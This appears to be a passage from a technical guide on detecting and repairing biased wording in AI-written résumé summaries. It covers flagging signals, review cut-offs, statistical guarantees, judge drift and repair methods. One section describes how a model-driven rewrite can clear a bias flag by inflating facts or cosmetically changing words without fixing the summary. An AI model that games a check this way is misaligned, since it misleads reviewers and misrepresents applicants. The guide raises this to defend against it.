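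Agency scores can be extreme at either end, so an operator can use |2*F* − 1|, where *F* is the share of the sample that scores lower. This value is close to 1 at both ends and 0 in the middle. An operator who worries only about wording that diminishes applicants can use 1 − *F* instead. Tied values all get the percentile at the middle of the range they occupy. For example, if 80% of repetitions leave a score unchanged, all of those repetitions are placed at about the 40th percentile.

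None of this requires human labels, but a percentile shows only that a value is rare. Only reviewers can determine whether rare values go with bad summaries.

### Combining the signals

Three invented summaries show how much the combining rule matters.

| Summary | Framing score | Judge disagreement | Repetition | Highest | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 40 | 50 | 99 | 40 | 63 |
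| B | 88 | 90 | 86 | 90 | 86 | 88 |
| C | 96 | 97 | 20 | 97 | 20 | 71 |

The "either" rule ranks by the highest percentile, so one extreme signal is enough, and it gives the order A, C, B. The "both" rule ranks by the lowest percentile, so every signal must be high, and it gives B, A, C. Ranking by the average gives B, C, A, and an operator can weight the average towards the signals that have worked best.

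The "either" rule catches problems that only one signal can detect, but it also includes every signal's false alarms. Three independent signals that each flag 5% of outputs would together flag 14.3%. To keep the total at 5%, each could flag only 1.7%. Under the "both" rule, three signals at 5% each would flag about one output in 8,000. Thode and colleagues report a similar tradeoff in screening research papers in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026). Keeping a paper if either of their models would include it found more of the relevant papers but also let in more irrelevant ones.

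Combining several signals to fill the queue may add little to using the best one alone. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested ways of choosing which of a model's answers about financial reports a person should check. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, the best single signal, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, caught 45% of Qwen3 8B's errors. A two-stage queue, which gave some places to answers that looked uncertain by other measures, also caught 45%. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the two-stage queue caught one or two percentage points more, a difference that could be due to chance. Among wrong answers that Llama repeated on all eight extra attempts, it caught only 16%, compared with 26% for the single signal, because 80% of the places had gone to visibly uncertain answers.

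This crowding out matters for summaries because the most obvious bad wording may produce neither disagreement nor instability. Until an operator has labels, the "either" rule with reserved places is the safest choice. In a queue of 500, the operator might reserve 250 places for the most extreme framing scores, 125 for the largest disagreements and 125 for the largest changes on repetition. After some months of reviews, the operator can fit weights, but should keep them only if they work better than the reserved places on new cases.

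### A cut-off from review capacity

Suppose a system writes 10,000 summaries a week and 2% of them, or 200, are harmful. Reviewers can't see what the model would have written under another name, so a summary counts as harmful here if a reviewer who compares it with the résumé would find the wording unfair to the applicant. The staff can review 500 flagged summaries a week, and 12% of those turn out to be harmful. They catch 60 harmful summaries, miss 140 and read 440 that were fine.

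*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, here 12%. *Recall* is the share of harmful outputs that get flagged, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Reviewing 500 summaries at random would catch only 10 harmful ones.

These figures are assumptions, and a sixfold improvement over chance may be too high. In the benchmark test by Shihab and colleagues, outputs on which the judges disagreed widely were wrong about 2.4 times as often as the average output. At that rate, 500 reviews would catch 24 harmful summaries.

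The next table varies the cut-off. Its other rows are also assumptions, chosen so that the flags get less reliable further down the ranking.

| Reviewed | Precision | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct among the flags added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 25 | 175 | 75 | 25% |
| 250 | 16% | 40 | 160 | 210 | 10% |
| 500 | 12% | 60 | 140 | 440 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 90 | 110 | 910 | 6% |
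| 2,000 | 6.5% | 130 | 70 | 1,870 | 4% |

Real queues also lose precision as they gain recall. *Confidently Wrong* examined answers that Qwen3 8B repeated every time. Of the most suspicious 5%, 79% were wrong, and these wrong answers made up 17% of the errors in the group. Reviewing the most suspicious 30% raised recall to 60% but lowered precision to 45%.

Review capacity is the simplest basis for a cut-off because it needs no labels. It also allows a fair comparison of signals, since each can be given the same number of reviews. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a judge's own confidence with a detector that reads internal activity, using the same review budget for both. The detector clearly found more errors in all six comparisons at a budget of 5%, but in only four at 10%. Operators should therefore compare signals using the number of reviews their staff can do.

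### A cut-off from costs

Capacity doesn't show whether 500 reviews a week is the right number. For that, the operator has to compare the cost of a review with the cost of missing a harmful summary. If a summary has probability *p* of being harmful, reviewing it is worthwhile when

*p* > cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a model that must either act on its own prediction or pass the case to a person. The model should pass the case on when its chance of being right is below one minus the ratio of the cost of a person's help to the cost of an error. If an error costs four times as much as help, the threshold is 75%.

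If the staff would do 15 reviews to avoid one miss, a flag is worth checking when *p* exceeds 1/15, or 6.7%. The flags ranked 251 to 500 are above this threshold at 8%, and the next 500 are below it at 6%, so the staff should stop at about 500. If they would do 20 reviews to avoid a miss, they should go on to 1,000, and if they would do 30, to 2,000. They should use the last column of the table to decide where to stop, because average precision is still 9% at 1,000 reviews even though the last 500 flags are below the 6.7% threshold.

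The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful summary they read. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) points out that this assumption gives an upper limit on catches, because the cases that reach a person tend to be the ambiguous ones. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful summaries, the 60 catches become 48 and the break-even probability rises from 6.7% to 8.3%.

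Catching some errors is also more useful than catching others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on how likely an error is, how much it matters, whether a review can fix it and what the review costs. Its evidence is modest. Ordering cases this way nearly tied with ordering them by likelihood of error alone on one measure, and its advantage on the other depended on assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix. The idea still suits hiring, where wording that moves a score by one point can decide the outcome for an applicant near the pass mark but not for one far above it. If a model scores the summaries, the operator can move flagged cases near the pass mark to the front of the queue.

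### How uncertain an extreme cut-off is

An operator might flag everything above the 99th percentile of a calibration sample of 1,000. Only ten outputs lie above that cut-off, and another sample would put it somewhere else. The standard error of the true flag rate is roughly

√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,000) = 0.3%

so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 summaries a week, the operator expects 100 flags and may get 40 or 160. A calibration sample of 10,000 would narrow the range to between 0.8% and 1.2%. At the 95th percentile, a sample of 1,000 gives a range of about 3.6% to 6.4%, or 360 to 640 flags a week. If many of the summaries answer the same few job postings, they resemble each other and the real uncertainty is larger.

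Flagging the 500 highest-ranked summaries each week avoids the problem, but applicants may have to wait until the week's ranking is complete. Daily batches of about 70 would shorten the delay. The number of flags also stays at 500 when the summaries get worse, so an operator who uses a fixed number should record the raw scores of the lowest-ranked summary in the queue and watch whether they become more extreme.

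### Reviewing outputs that raised no flag

Reviewing flagged summaries measures precision but not recall, because nobody reads the 9,500 summaries that passed. The missed cases may be numerous and hard to detect from the signals. In *Confidently Wrong*, Qwen3 8B gave the same wrong answer on every attempt for 19% of the questions, which was nearly two-thirds of its errors. A disagreement flag would have missed these, along with every error that all of Kohli's judges shared. The only way to find out what the flags miss is to review a random sample of the summaries that passed.

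A random sample of unflagged outputs can contain no harmful cases even when many were missed. If a share *p* of the unflagged outputs is harmful, the chance of drawing *n* outputs with none harmful is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so if none of the *n* outputs is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is about 3 ÷ *n* (the *rule of three*). Finding no harmful summaries in a sample of 300 is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, or 95 missed cases among the 9,500 unflagged summaries.

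The operator can estimate how many harmful summaries the system misses only by reviewing some that it did not flag. Suppose 50 of the 500 weekly review places go to random unflagged summaries. They replace the 50 least promising flagged summaries, which would have included about four harmful ones at most. The random summaries will include 0.7 harmful ones a week on average, and nearly half of the weeks will have none. After six weeks, the sample of 300 should contain about four. If it contains four, the plausible rate of harmful summaries among those not flagged is between 0.4% and 3.4%. At those rates, the system misses between 35 and 320 harmful summaries a week, and its recall is between 16% and 63%.

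Reviewers shouldn't know which summaries come from the random sample, since they may look harder at a flagged one. The sampling rate can also vary between groups of summaries. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines model ratings of every output with human ratings of a planned subset, and calculates how many of each the estimate needs. An operator could draw 100 of the 1,000 summaries just below the cut-off and 50 of the other 8,500. Each harmful case from the first group then counts as 10, and each one from the second counts as 170. The estimate is unbiased, although a single harmful case in the second group changes it a lot.

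### Outputs too rare to find by sampling

An operator may want to know how often the model would write something extreme for a particular résumé and posting, even if only once in 10,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using its most likely words. With random variation and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

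Part of that rise may come from mistakes by the judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly labels one answer in 10,000 as harmful has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 10,000 answers. False positives affect estimates of how often harm occurs less than tests of whether it ever occurs, but they still limit how small a rate can be measured.

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful text more often, draw samples from the altered model, and give each harmful sample the weight

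weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

Suppose the original model writes a certain kind of sentence once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model writes it once in ten. If that ratio is the same for every sentence of this kind, each has a weight of 0.001. About 50 will appear in 500 samples from the altered model, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would probably have contained none. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

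The method needs access to the model's internals, so it would work for Gemma or Llama but not for a model behind a commercial interface. Nobody appears to have tried it on résumé summaries, where the altered model would have to write more diminishing text instead of more dangerous text. Rewording a request in ordinary ways sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one résumé is a poor guide to the probability for a slightly different one. The method is more useful for studying kinds of résumé before launch than for filling a weekly queue.

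### Thresholds with a guarantee

Statisticians have developed ways to choose a threshold so that an error rate stays below a stated limit. *Conformal risk control* keeps it below the limit on average. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to alarms on model outputs. If the operator has *n* harmful summaries that people have labelled, and a cut-off would miss *m* of them, the cut-off is acceptable when

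(*m* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest tolerable share of misses. With 200 harmful summaries and a limit of 30%, the cut-off may miss up to 59. The average covers all the calibration samples that the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still lead to a cut-off that misses more than 30%. A stricter method keeps the rate below the limit with a stated probability. For 90% confidence, an exact binomial calculation would allow about 51 misses instead of 59.

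The formula requires labeled harmful summaries, which take a lot of reading to find. If 2% of summaries are harmful, reviewers need to read about 10,000 random ones to find 200. They can't substitute harmful summaries found through the flags, because the signals have already detected those. Limiting false alarms takes much less reading because harmless summaries are plentiful, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on misses.

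A guarantee also cannot improve a weak signal. In the weekly example, missing no more than 30% would require more than 2,000 reviews. Schirmer and colleagues kept false alarms under control in both of their tests of harmful text, but they caught nearly all the unsafe outputs only with a detector trained for the task, and less than 80% with a general-purpose one.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a different guarantee, on how often a judge agrees with people on the cases it decides itself. The judge decides a case when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes it to a stronger judge, or leaves it undecided if none is left. The method lowers the threshold step by step from the strictest value and stops before the upper confidence bound on the error rate exceeds the limit. The paper also tests the usual shortcut of choosing the most lenient threshold that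 meets the target on the calibration data. On comparisons of summaries, with 500 labelled items and a target of 90% agreement, the paper's method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials, while the shortcut with GPT-4 met it in 47.5%. The shortcut fails about half the time because it puts the threshold right at the limit, so chance determines whether it meets the target. The safer method decided almost as many cases, 55.7% compared with 57.7%.

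When harm is rare, however, a guarantee about the accepted cases can be almost meaningless. In the weekly example, 98.5% of the unflagged summaries are fine even though the system misses 70% of the harmful ones. An operator who flagged nothing would still meet a guarantee that 98% of unflagged summaries are fine. The limit therefore has to apply to the share of harmful summaries missed.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites *quantile risk control*, which is useful for rare, large losses because it limits a high percentile of the loss instead of its average. The simplest version needs only 299 random outputs, because the chance that all of them fall below the true 99th percentile is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. If the largest change on repetition in the sample is 0.50, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 1% of summaries change by more than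 0.50.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A cheap judge can settle the clear cases and *escalate* the rest to a stronger judge or a person. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with Jev, the decision model that returns only probabilities. When Jev's confidence was below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra decided instead. The system escalated 31.5% of 1,610 held-out pairs of answers, including 85% of the pairs Jev got wrong. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

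The same threshold escalated 25% of pairs on a benchmark of ordinary preferences and 65% on one with harder questions about correctness. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, a threshold of 0.7, chosen using a small mixed sample, gained 0.8 points on the first benchmark and lost 4.8 on the second. A threshold set on office jobs could likewise produce a different workload and worse results when used for nursing jobs.

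About 100 labelled items can be enough to set a threshold if the operator allows for sampling error. Li and colleagues wanted the combined system to be at most two points less accurate than the stronger judge. When they chose a threshold by its measured accuracy loss, the system broke that limit in 40% to 50% of simulations. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within the limit cut failures to about 5%, and also setting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut them to 0.6%. In a live test on 570 new pairs, that rule escalated 74% of cases and exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy.

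These tests mostly involved answers that were right or wrong. On free prose without a reference text, Jev agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time while reporting an average confidence of 0.91, and its confidence was useless for finding its errors. The two other judges in that test were hardly better. On summaries that came with the source document, Jev agreed with human labels 69.8% of the time. This is another reason to give a judge the résumé, and a reason not to remove summaries from the human queue just because a judge is confident.

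Letting a model decide when it needs help is riskier still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models predictions to make, such as whether a lender approved a loan, along with a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Some models acted on their predictions even when the accuracy was barely above 50%, while others escalated even when it was over 90%. Size and model family didn't explain the difference. When the researchers stated that an error was four times as bad as escalating, the share of cases in which Qwen3.5 9B chose the option with the lower expected loss rose from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason as well raised the share to 78.8%.

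Fine-tuning the model to write out the cost calculation brought the figure to essentially 100%. But the prompt had supplied the accuracy, so the training taught the model to apply a formula to a given number. When the prompt left that number out, the figure fell to about 84%. An operator can do the same arithmetic outside the model, but still has to estimate the probability, which is the difficult part.

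### When a threshold goes stale

Every guarantee above assumes that the calibration outputs and the new ones come from the same source, so their order doesn't matter. Model updates and new kinds of vacancy break that assumption. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) explains that no method can then promise the same error rate without a further assumption about how the old and new data are related. Jung and colleagues still met their target in more than 90% of trials when they calibrated on answers from one set of models and tested on another. But in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a study of limits on what AI agents may do with software tools, fixed thresholds broke their limits more often as the new data moved further from the calibration data. Recalibrating roughly halved the violations when the shift was large.

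Judge updates can rearrange the queue even if the summaries stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed with the update, though some of that turnover is ordinary noise. Each kind of change needs its own remedy:

- Qwen 3.6 mostly scored everything a little higher than Qwen 3.5. New percentiles correct this, because the order is largely intact.
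- If the order changes, no conversion of old scores will restore it, and the new judge has to rescore the calibration sample.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. The operator should keep such a judge out of the queue.

About 200 calls on a fixed set of examples were enough to tell these cases apart.

An operator should check the thresholds when any of these signs appears:

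- The summarising model, its prompt or the software that runs it changes.
- A judge or its rubric changes, or its scores on a fixed set of summaries move.
- The weekly flag rate leaves its usual range.
- Many more summaries than before share one score.
- Reviewers confirm a smaller share of flags, or find more harmful cases in the random sample.
- The mix of jobs, countries or languages changes.

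Checking often without adjusting for it produces false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a common test, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Even a weekly check with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per check reduces that chance to about 5%.

A jump in the flag rate can mean that the summaries have got worse or that a judge has changed. Li separates the two by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. Since the items never change, only a change in the judge can move their scores. This method identified a real judge update in all 60 trials. An operator should run this check before recalculating any percentiles, because new percentiles will bring the flag rate back to 5% in either case. If the summaries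 have got worse, recalculating would let through some wording that would previously have been flagged.

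## What to do with a flagged output

When a summary is flagged as unusual, the operator can drop its last sentence, generate it again, rewrite it or ask a person to look at it. The right choice depends on what is wrong. *Chance wording* is a phrase that would probably be different in another run. *Name-dependent wording* changes when the applicant's name changes. *Slanted wording* stays much the same across runs and names but still undersells the applicant, as when a model describes every secretary as merely supporting other people's work.

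### Removing the name before generation

An alternative to repairing summaries is to remove the applicant's name before the model writes them. The software replaces the name with a reference number, generates the summary and then restores the name. It also has to catch the name in email addresses, profile links and file names, where it often appears. This measure requires almost no extra resources and applies to every applicant.

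How much removing names helps depends on the model. For Gemma's most affected pair of groups, 9.6% of name swaps moved the agency score past the threshold, compared with about 5% of repeated runs. Without names, summaries of identical résumés would differ only because of variation between runs, so nearly half of those large changes should disappear. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate would fall only from 5.3% to about 5%. These are estimates, because Nghiem and colleagues did not generate summaries from résumés without names.

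Résumés also contain other clues to a person's group. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested how people respond to biased hiring advice. Because names alone are ambiguous, they signalled race through both names and roles such as treasurer of a Black student union. Deleting such a line would hide the clue but also the applicant's experience of handling money. Replacing it with "treasurer of a student organisation" keeps most of the achievement.

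The closest evidence on masking comes from *Prompt Fairness* (Zhong, Teku and Tandon, 2025). The researchers had a model rephrase prompts in styles it associated with white and Black men and women, then measured how much the distribution of a second model's answers differed across the four groups. Removing stylistic and demographic cues and generating several answers reduced the largest difference from 0.28 to 0.22, where 0 means identical distributions. These figures don't separate the effects of masking and generating several answers, and the study tested the style of whole prompts, not names on résumés.

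### Telling the model to ignore personal characteristics

An operator who needs the name in the prompt might instead tell the model to disregard it. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested this with 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. Each scenario stated a decision, and the model had to explain it for two people who differed only in a demographic attribute, usually signalled by a name. One added instruction was to ignore all personal characteristics, and another was to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations.

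Veldanda tried both instructions on Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the two models with the largest gaps, and compared eight measures. Of the 32 comparisons, 26 showed no significant improvement. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length, sentiment, hedging or complexity. Qwen3's average length gap rose from 74 to 101 words with the instruction to ignore personal characteristics, though that increase could be due to chance.

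Four of the six significant results came from a measure of how much an explanation changes when the decision is reversed. The gap between groups on this measure fell by 78% to 95%. Veldanda points out that the explanations could have become equally specific for everyone or equally generic. In the other two significant results, the gap between groups in the number of distinct reasons fell modestly for GPT-OSS.

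The experiment has no repetition baseline, which makes the negative results hard to interpret. If much of the 74-word gap came from variation between runs, that part would have remained even if the model had ignored the name completely. In the résumé experiment, the prompt told the models not to mention names or sensitive attributes, yet changing the name still affected three of the four models' wording more than repetition did. Nghiem and colleagues cite earlier work in which more elaborate prompts, such as those telling the model to reason from facts, did reduce bias. Still, deleting the name is a simpler and more certain way to remove its influence than any instruction.

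### Dropping the evaluative sentence

When a summary is flagged, the repair that takes the least compute is to delete the evaluative sentence and keep the other three, which needs no further model call. This removes any fault in the deleted sentence, including slanted wording. It does not fix faults in the choice of facts or in the factual sentences, which can also change with the name.

Nobody has tested how well deleting the summary's last sentence, the evaluative one, works. The hiring simulation had no condition in which judges read only the three factual sentences. Among the groups with the most variable evaluative sentences, large fit gaps were about twice as common when the GPT judge read the full summary as when it read the résumé. Deleting the evaluative sentence might remove most of that difference, but only if that sentence causes it.

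Deleting the closing sentence only for flagged applicants could also harm them, because everyone else's summary would still end with a recommendation. The GPT judge rated GPT-4o-mini's full summaries about two points higher for fit than résumés, so the format alone may raise a score, and a summary shortened to three sentences might score somewhere in between. An operator who deletes the sentence should therefore delete it for every applicant for the same job.

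### Taking the median of several versions

The operator can also generate four more versions of a flagged summary, score all five and keep the one with the middle score. If 500 of 10,000 summaries are flagged each week, this adds 2,000 generations, an increase of 20%.

The scores also help identify the fault. Suppose the flagged summary scored 0.08 for agency and the new versions score 0.61, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74. The low score came from chance wording, and the version at 0.66, the median of the five, can replace the original. If all five score between 0.06 and 0.11, the wording is stable and the median is no better than the original, so the summary needs a different repair.

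The earlier example of a usual wording and one alternative shows how much the median can help. If the alternative appears with probability *a* on each run, it becomes the median of five versions only when it appears at least three times:

P(alternative is the median) = 10*a*³(1 − *a*)² + 5*a*⁴(1 − *a*) + *a*⁵

With *a* at 0.106, the value implied by Gemma's results in that example, the chance falls from 10.6% to 1.0%.

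The median doesn't reliably remove the effect of a name. If one name raises *a*, the chance of the alternative wording, from 10% to 20%, taking the median roughly halves the gap, from 10 percentage points to 5. But if the chance is 40% with one name and 60% with another, the median widens the gap from 20 points to more than 36, because it favors whichever wording is already more likely for each name. This is a good reason to remove names before taking the median.

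Zhong and colleagues got a clearer improvement from voting on a task with short answers. A model predicted people's incomes from prompts in the styles of the four groups, and the researchers kept the most common answer across several rewordings. The largest difference between groups fell from about 0.16 to about 0.09. Paragraphs have no most common answer, so the version with the median score on one property, such as agency, has to be used instead. That version may have an extreme score on another property, such as subjectivity.

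### Rewriting under style constraints

Rewriting keeps an evaluative sentence but changes its style. A model receives the flagged sentence and instructions such as "use the résumé's own verbs" or "don't add adjectives". Unlike using the median, rewriting can repair slanted wording, but it can also alter the facts or replace one slant with another.

The most detailed test is in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026). It used short persuasive messages about climate and energy that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 wrote for particular audiences. Each of 660 gender pairs had one message for men and one for women, with the same topic, position, region and model. For age, each of 330 contexts had one message for each of four age groups, which gives six pairs per context and 1,980 age contrasts in total.

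Islam measured each message with the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), which comes from an earlier audit of the same messages, *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026):

PBI = agency + certainty + 0.1 × imperatives

The agency term compares verbs that present someone as in control with verbs that don't. The certainty term compares words like "will" and "definitely" with words like "might" and "perhaps". The third term measures commands. A program computes all three from the text, so the same message always gets the same score. A pair's PBI gap is the absolute difference between its two scores.

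Islam gave the editing, the selection and the evaluation to separate models:

1. Qwen2.5 7B rewrote either message to bring it closer to the other in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth.
2. DeepSeek V3.1, the selection judge, rated the remaining difference on each of these four properties from 0 to 3. The system accepted an edit only if the average difference fell, the PBI gap rose by no more than 0.10, and the new text stayed close to the old in wording and length.
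3. Gemma 4 31B rated the final pairs without knowing the audience or whether anyone had edited the text. Olmo 3.1 32B, from a different model family, later rated the same pairs.

The third step is essential because an edit is accepted only if it improves the selection judge's rating. Testing whether the edits helped therefore requires a judge that took no part in choosing them.

The table compares three editing rules with leaving every pair unchanged. "Lower PBI" always edits the message with the lower index. "Adaptive" considers an edit to either message and accepts at most one. "Both" edits the two messages together. Each cell gives the gender result, then the age result. The changes are in Gemma's ratings.

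| Rule | Pairs edited | Change in average of four differences | Change in overall difference | Pairs with a content warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower PBI | 21% / 23% | −0.009 / −0.018 | −0.017 / −0.014 | 13.0% / 13.3% |
| Adaptive | 37% / 39% | −0.022 / −0.026 | −0.032 / −0.025 | 24.1% / 23.0% |
| Both | 18% / 16% | −0.027 / −0.030 | −0.035 / −0.027 | 15.5% / 14.0% |

The reductions are very small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, though all but the first figure in the table are statistically significant. The overall difference for gender started at about 1.25, so the adaptive rule reduced it by less than 3%. Of the 242 gender pairs that this rule edited, Gemma's overall rating improved for 26, worsened for 5 and stayed the same for 211. Most of the rule's advantage over the lower-PBI rule came from editing more pairs rather than from choosing the better message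 to edit.

The content warnings come from automatic checks for changes in meaning, which cover all pairs, including unedited ones. The checks flagged between 58.5% and 66.5% of the messages that the system edited. Nearly all of these warnings came from a check on whether the old and new texts implied each other, which is a strict test for a reworded slogan. A more direct check for contradictions flagged only 3% to 10% of edits. Islam treats the warnings as a screen, not a count of real errors, but some errors were serious. One accepted edit changed the audience from young women to older women and replaced advice about saving energy with support for a policy.

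### How a better score can hide worse text

Islam also tested edits that aimed only to bring the two PBI scores together. The results for gender were:

| Method | PBI gap | Average difference rated by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Rule-based word changes | 0.309 | 0.761 |
| All Qwen rewrites | 0.565 | 0.798 |
| Qwen rewrites that passed PBI and wording checks | 0.504 | 0.741 |

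The word changes more than halved the PBI gap but made the messages more different, as evaluated by Gemma. The same happened with the age contrasts and with Olmo as the evaluator. The increase of 0.053 is about twice the largest reduction that any rule in the previous table achieved for gender. An operator who tracked only the PBI would have missed this increase and reported a large success.

This can happen because the index is a sum. Suppose one message scores 0.6 for agency and 0.2 for certainty, and the other scores 0.2 for both. The gap is 0.4. If adding confident words to the second message raises its certainty to 0.6, both messages total 0.8 and the gap is zero. But the messages now differ in both agency and certainty, where before they differed only in agency. The index also leaves out warmth, which varied consistently with the age of the audience. Islam doesn't establish which mechanism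 caused the result.

In résumé monitoring, a rewrite can clear a flag without improving the summary. If a summary is flagged for high subjectivity, deleting "key" from "key duties" may clear the flag without changing how the sentence presents the applicant. If it is flagged for low agency, a rewriter can clear the flag by changing "supported the budget process" to "led the budget process", which may be false. The score that raised the flag therefore shouldn't also be used to judge whether the repair worked. A judge that has the relevant résumé lines should decide whether to accept the rewrite, and a different judge should evaluate a sample of the results.

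Islam's rewriter had a second message to move towards, which a live system also lacks. The system should instead use the résumé and make the rewritten sentence as strong as the facts support, even if its score stays extreme. Aiming for the middle of the usual score range would make a chief executive and a receptionist sound alike.

### Comparing ratings before and after a repair

Islam's two evaluators disagreed about how different the messages were. Olmo's average ratings were higher than Gemma's on every property, by 0.06 to 0.78 points. The largest gap was for certainty, where they gave the same rating to only 24.6% of pairs. Rewording Gemma's instructions also changed its average ratings, by 0.04 to 0.27 points. Each of these shifts is larger than the effect of any editing rule.

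Comparisons by the same judge were much more reliable. Every editing rule in the first table reduced the average difference under both judges. The adaptive rule beat the lower-PBI rule in all eight comparisons across the two judges, and seven of those results were statistically clear. A judge's usual severity cancels out when it rates both the original and the edited version. For example, if Gemma rates the difference between two messages at 1 before and after an edit, and Olmo rates it at 2 both times, both sets of ratings show no change. Comparing Gemma's rating before the edit with Olmo's rating after it would make the difference appear to have doubled.

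The same judge, with the same instructions, should rate both the original and the repaired summary. Even then, a lower rating may not reflect a difference that readers would notice. One person rated 160 of Islam's pairs without knowing which had edits, and those ratings correlated with the models' at only 0.21 to 0.35. When rating repeated items, that person gave the same answer only 54% of the time, so inconsistency may partly explain the weak correlation.

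### Writing the facts and the evaluation separately

The two-step system that Nghiem and colleagues propose is a larger change, because it requires a redesign and at least one extra model call for every applicant. The first step extracts facts and checks each one against the résumé. The second step receives only the checked facts and the job posting, and writes the evaluative sentence under style constraints.

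If the second step never receives the name, the name can affect the evaluation only through the facts that the first step selected. The design also prevents the evaluation from relying on invented facts that the check has caught. Wording can still vary by chance in both steps, and the second step can still slant its account of accurate facts. It also can't restore an achievement that the first step omitted.

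A fixed sentence pattern would reduce the remaining variation. For example, the second step could state which of the posting's requirements the résumé meets and which it doesn't mention. The model would then have little room to choose between "able to direct staff" and "staff management". But a fixed pattern also prevents useful judgements, such as noticing that someone who ran a restaurant has experience relevant to managing a shop.

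The paper did not test this proposal. A two-step system would also make anchoring easy to measure properly, because the operator could keep the facts fixed and regenerate only the last sentence.

### Sending the summary to a person

Human review costs the most but can in principle repair all three faults. At five minutes each, reviewing 500 summaries a week would take about 42 hours, which is a full-time job for one employee. It is uncertain whether that person would correct the model's wording or adopt it.

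Wilson and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that people follow a model's recommendations. They recruited 575 people online and kept usable data from 528, covering 1,526 screening tasks. In each task, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. These four had similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant did the first task alone and three more with recommendations from a simulated AI system. The recommendations were balanced in one of those three, moderately favoured one race in another, and included only candidates of one race in the third.

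Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the system recommended only candidates of one race, participants favoured that race in 85% to 91% of cases. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants favoured white candidates at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the system's. Participants who rated the advice as poor still followed it to some extent. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that policies that rely on a human in the loop don't solve this problem.

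The experiment probably overstates how often a reviewer would accept a bad summary. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the advice and could use it to break a tie. A reviewer who checks a sentence against the résumé may find evidence that contradicts it. However, biased wording is harder to notice than a list that recommends only white candidates. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, extreme advice shifted choices by only 4% on average when it matched a familiar stereotype, but equally extreme advice against the stereotype shifted them by 49%. They apparently resisted the bias they recognised, and few reviewers would recognise "staff management" as a sign of bias.

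*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. It compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the automatic ones, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. Those recruiters worked from the CVs, while participants in the Wilson experiment saw a recommendation with each résumé. The studies also differ in many other ways, but both suggest that reviewers should form a view of the applicant before seeing what the model wrote.

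### What the reviewer should see

A review page could follow this order:

1. Show the job's requirements and the résumé, with the name and other clues to group masked. Otherwise the reviewer can bring back the bias that masking removed.
2. Ask the reviewer to mark which requirements the résumé meets.
3. Show the flagged evaluative sentence beside a second version from another run, in random order and without scores.
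4. Ask whether the résumé supports each sentence and whether either one undersells the applicant.
5. Let the reviewer pick a sentence, edit one or write a new one.

Showing readers two versions should make framing easier to notice, because they can compare the wording. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people relied less on biased hiring recommendations once they noticed the bias. They also cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model changed people's views, so editing a model's sentence may be riskier than writing a new one from the résumé.

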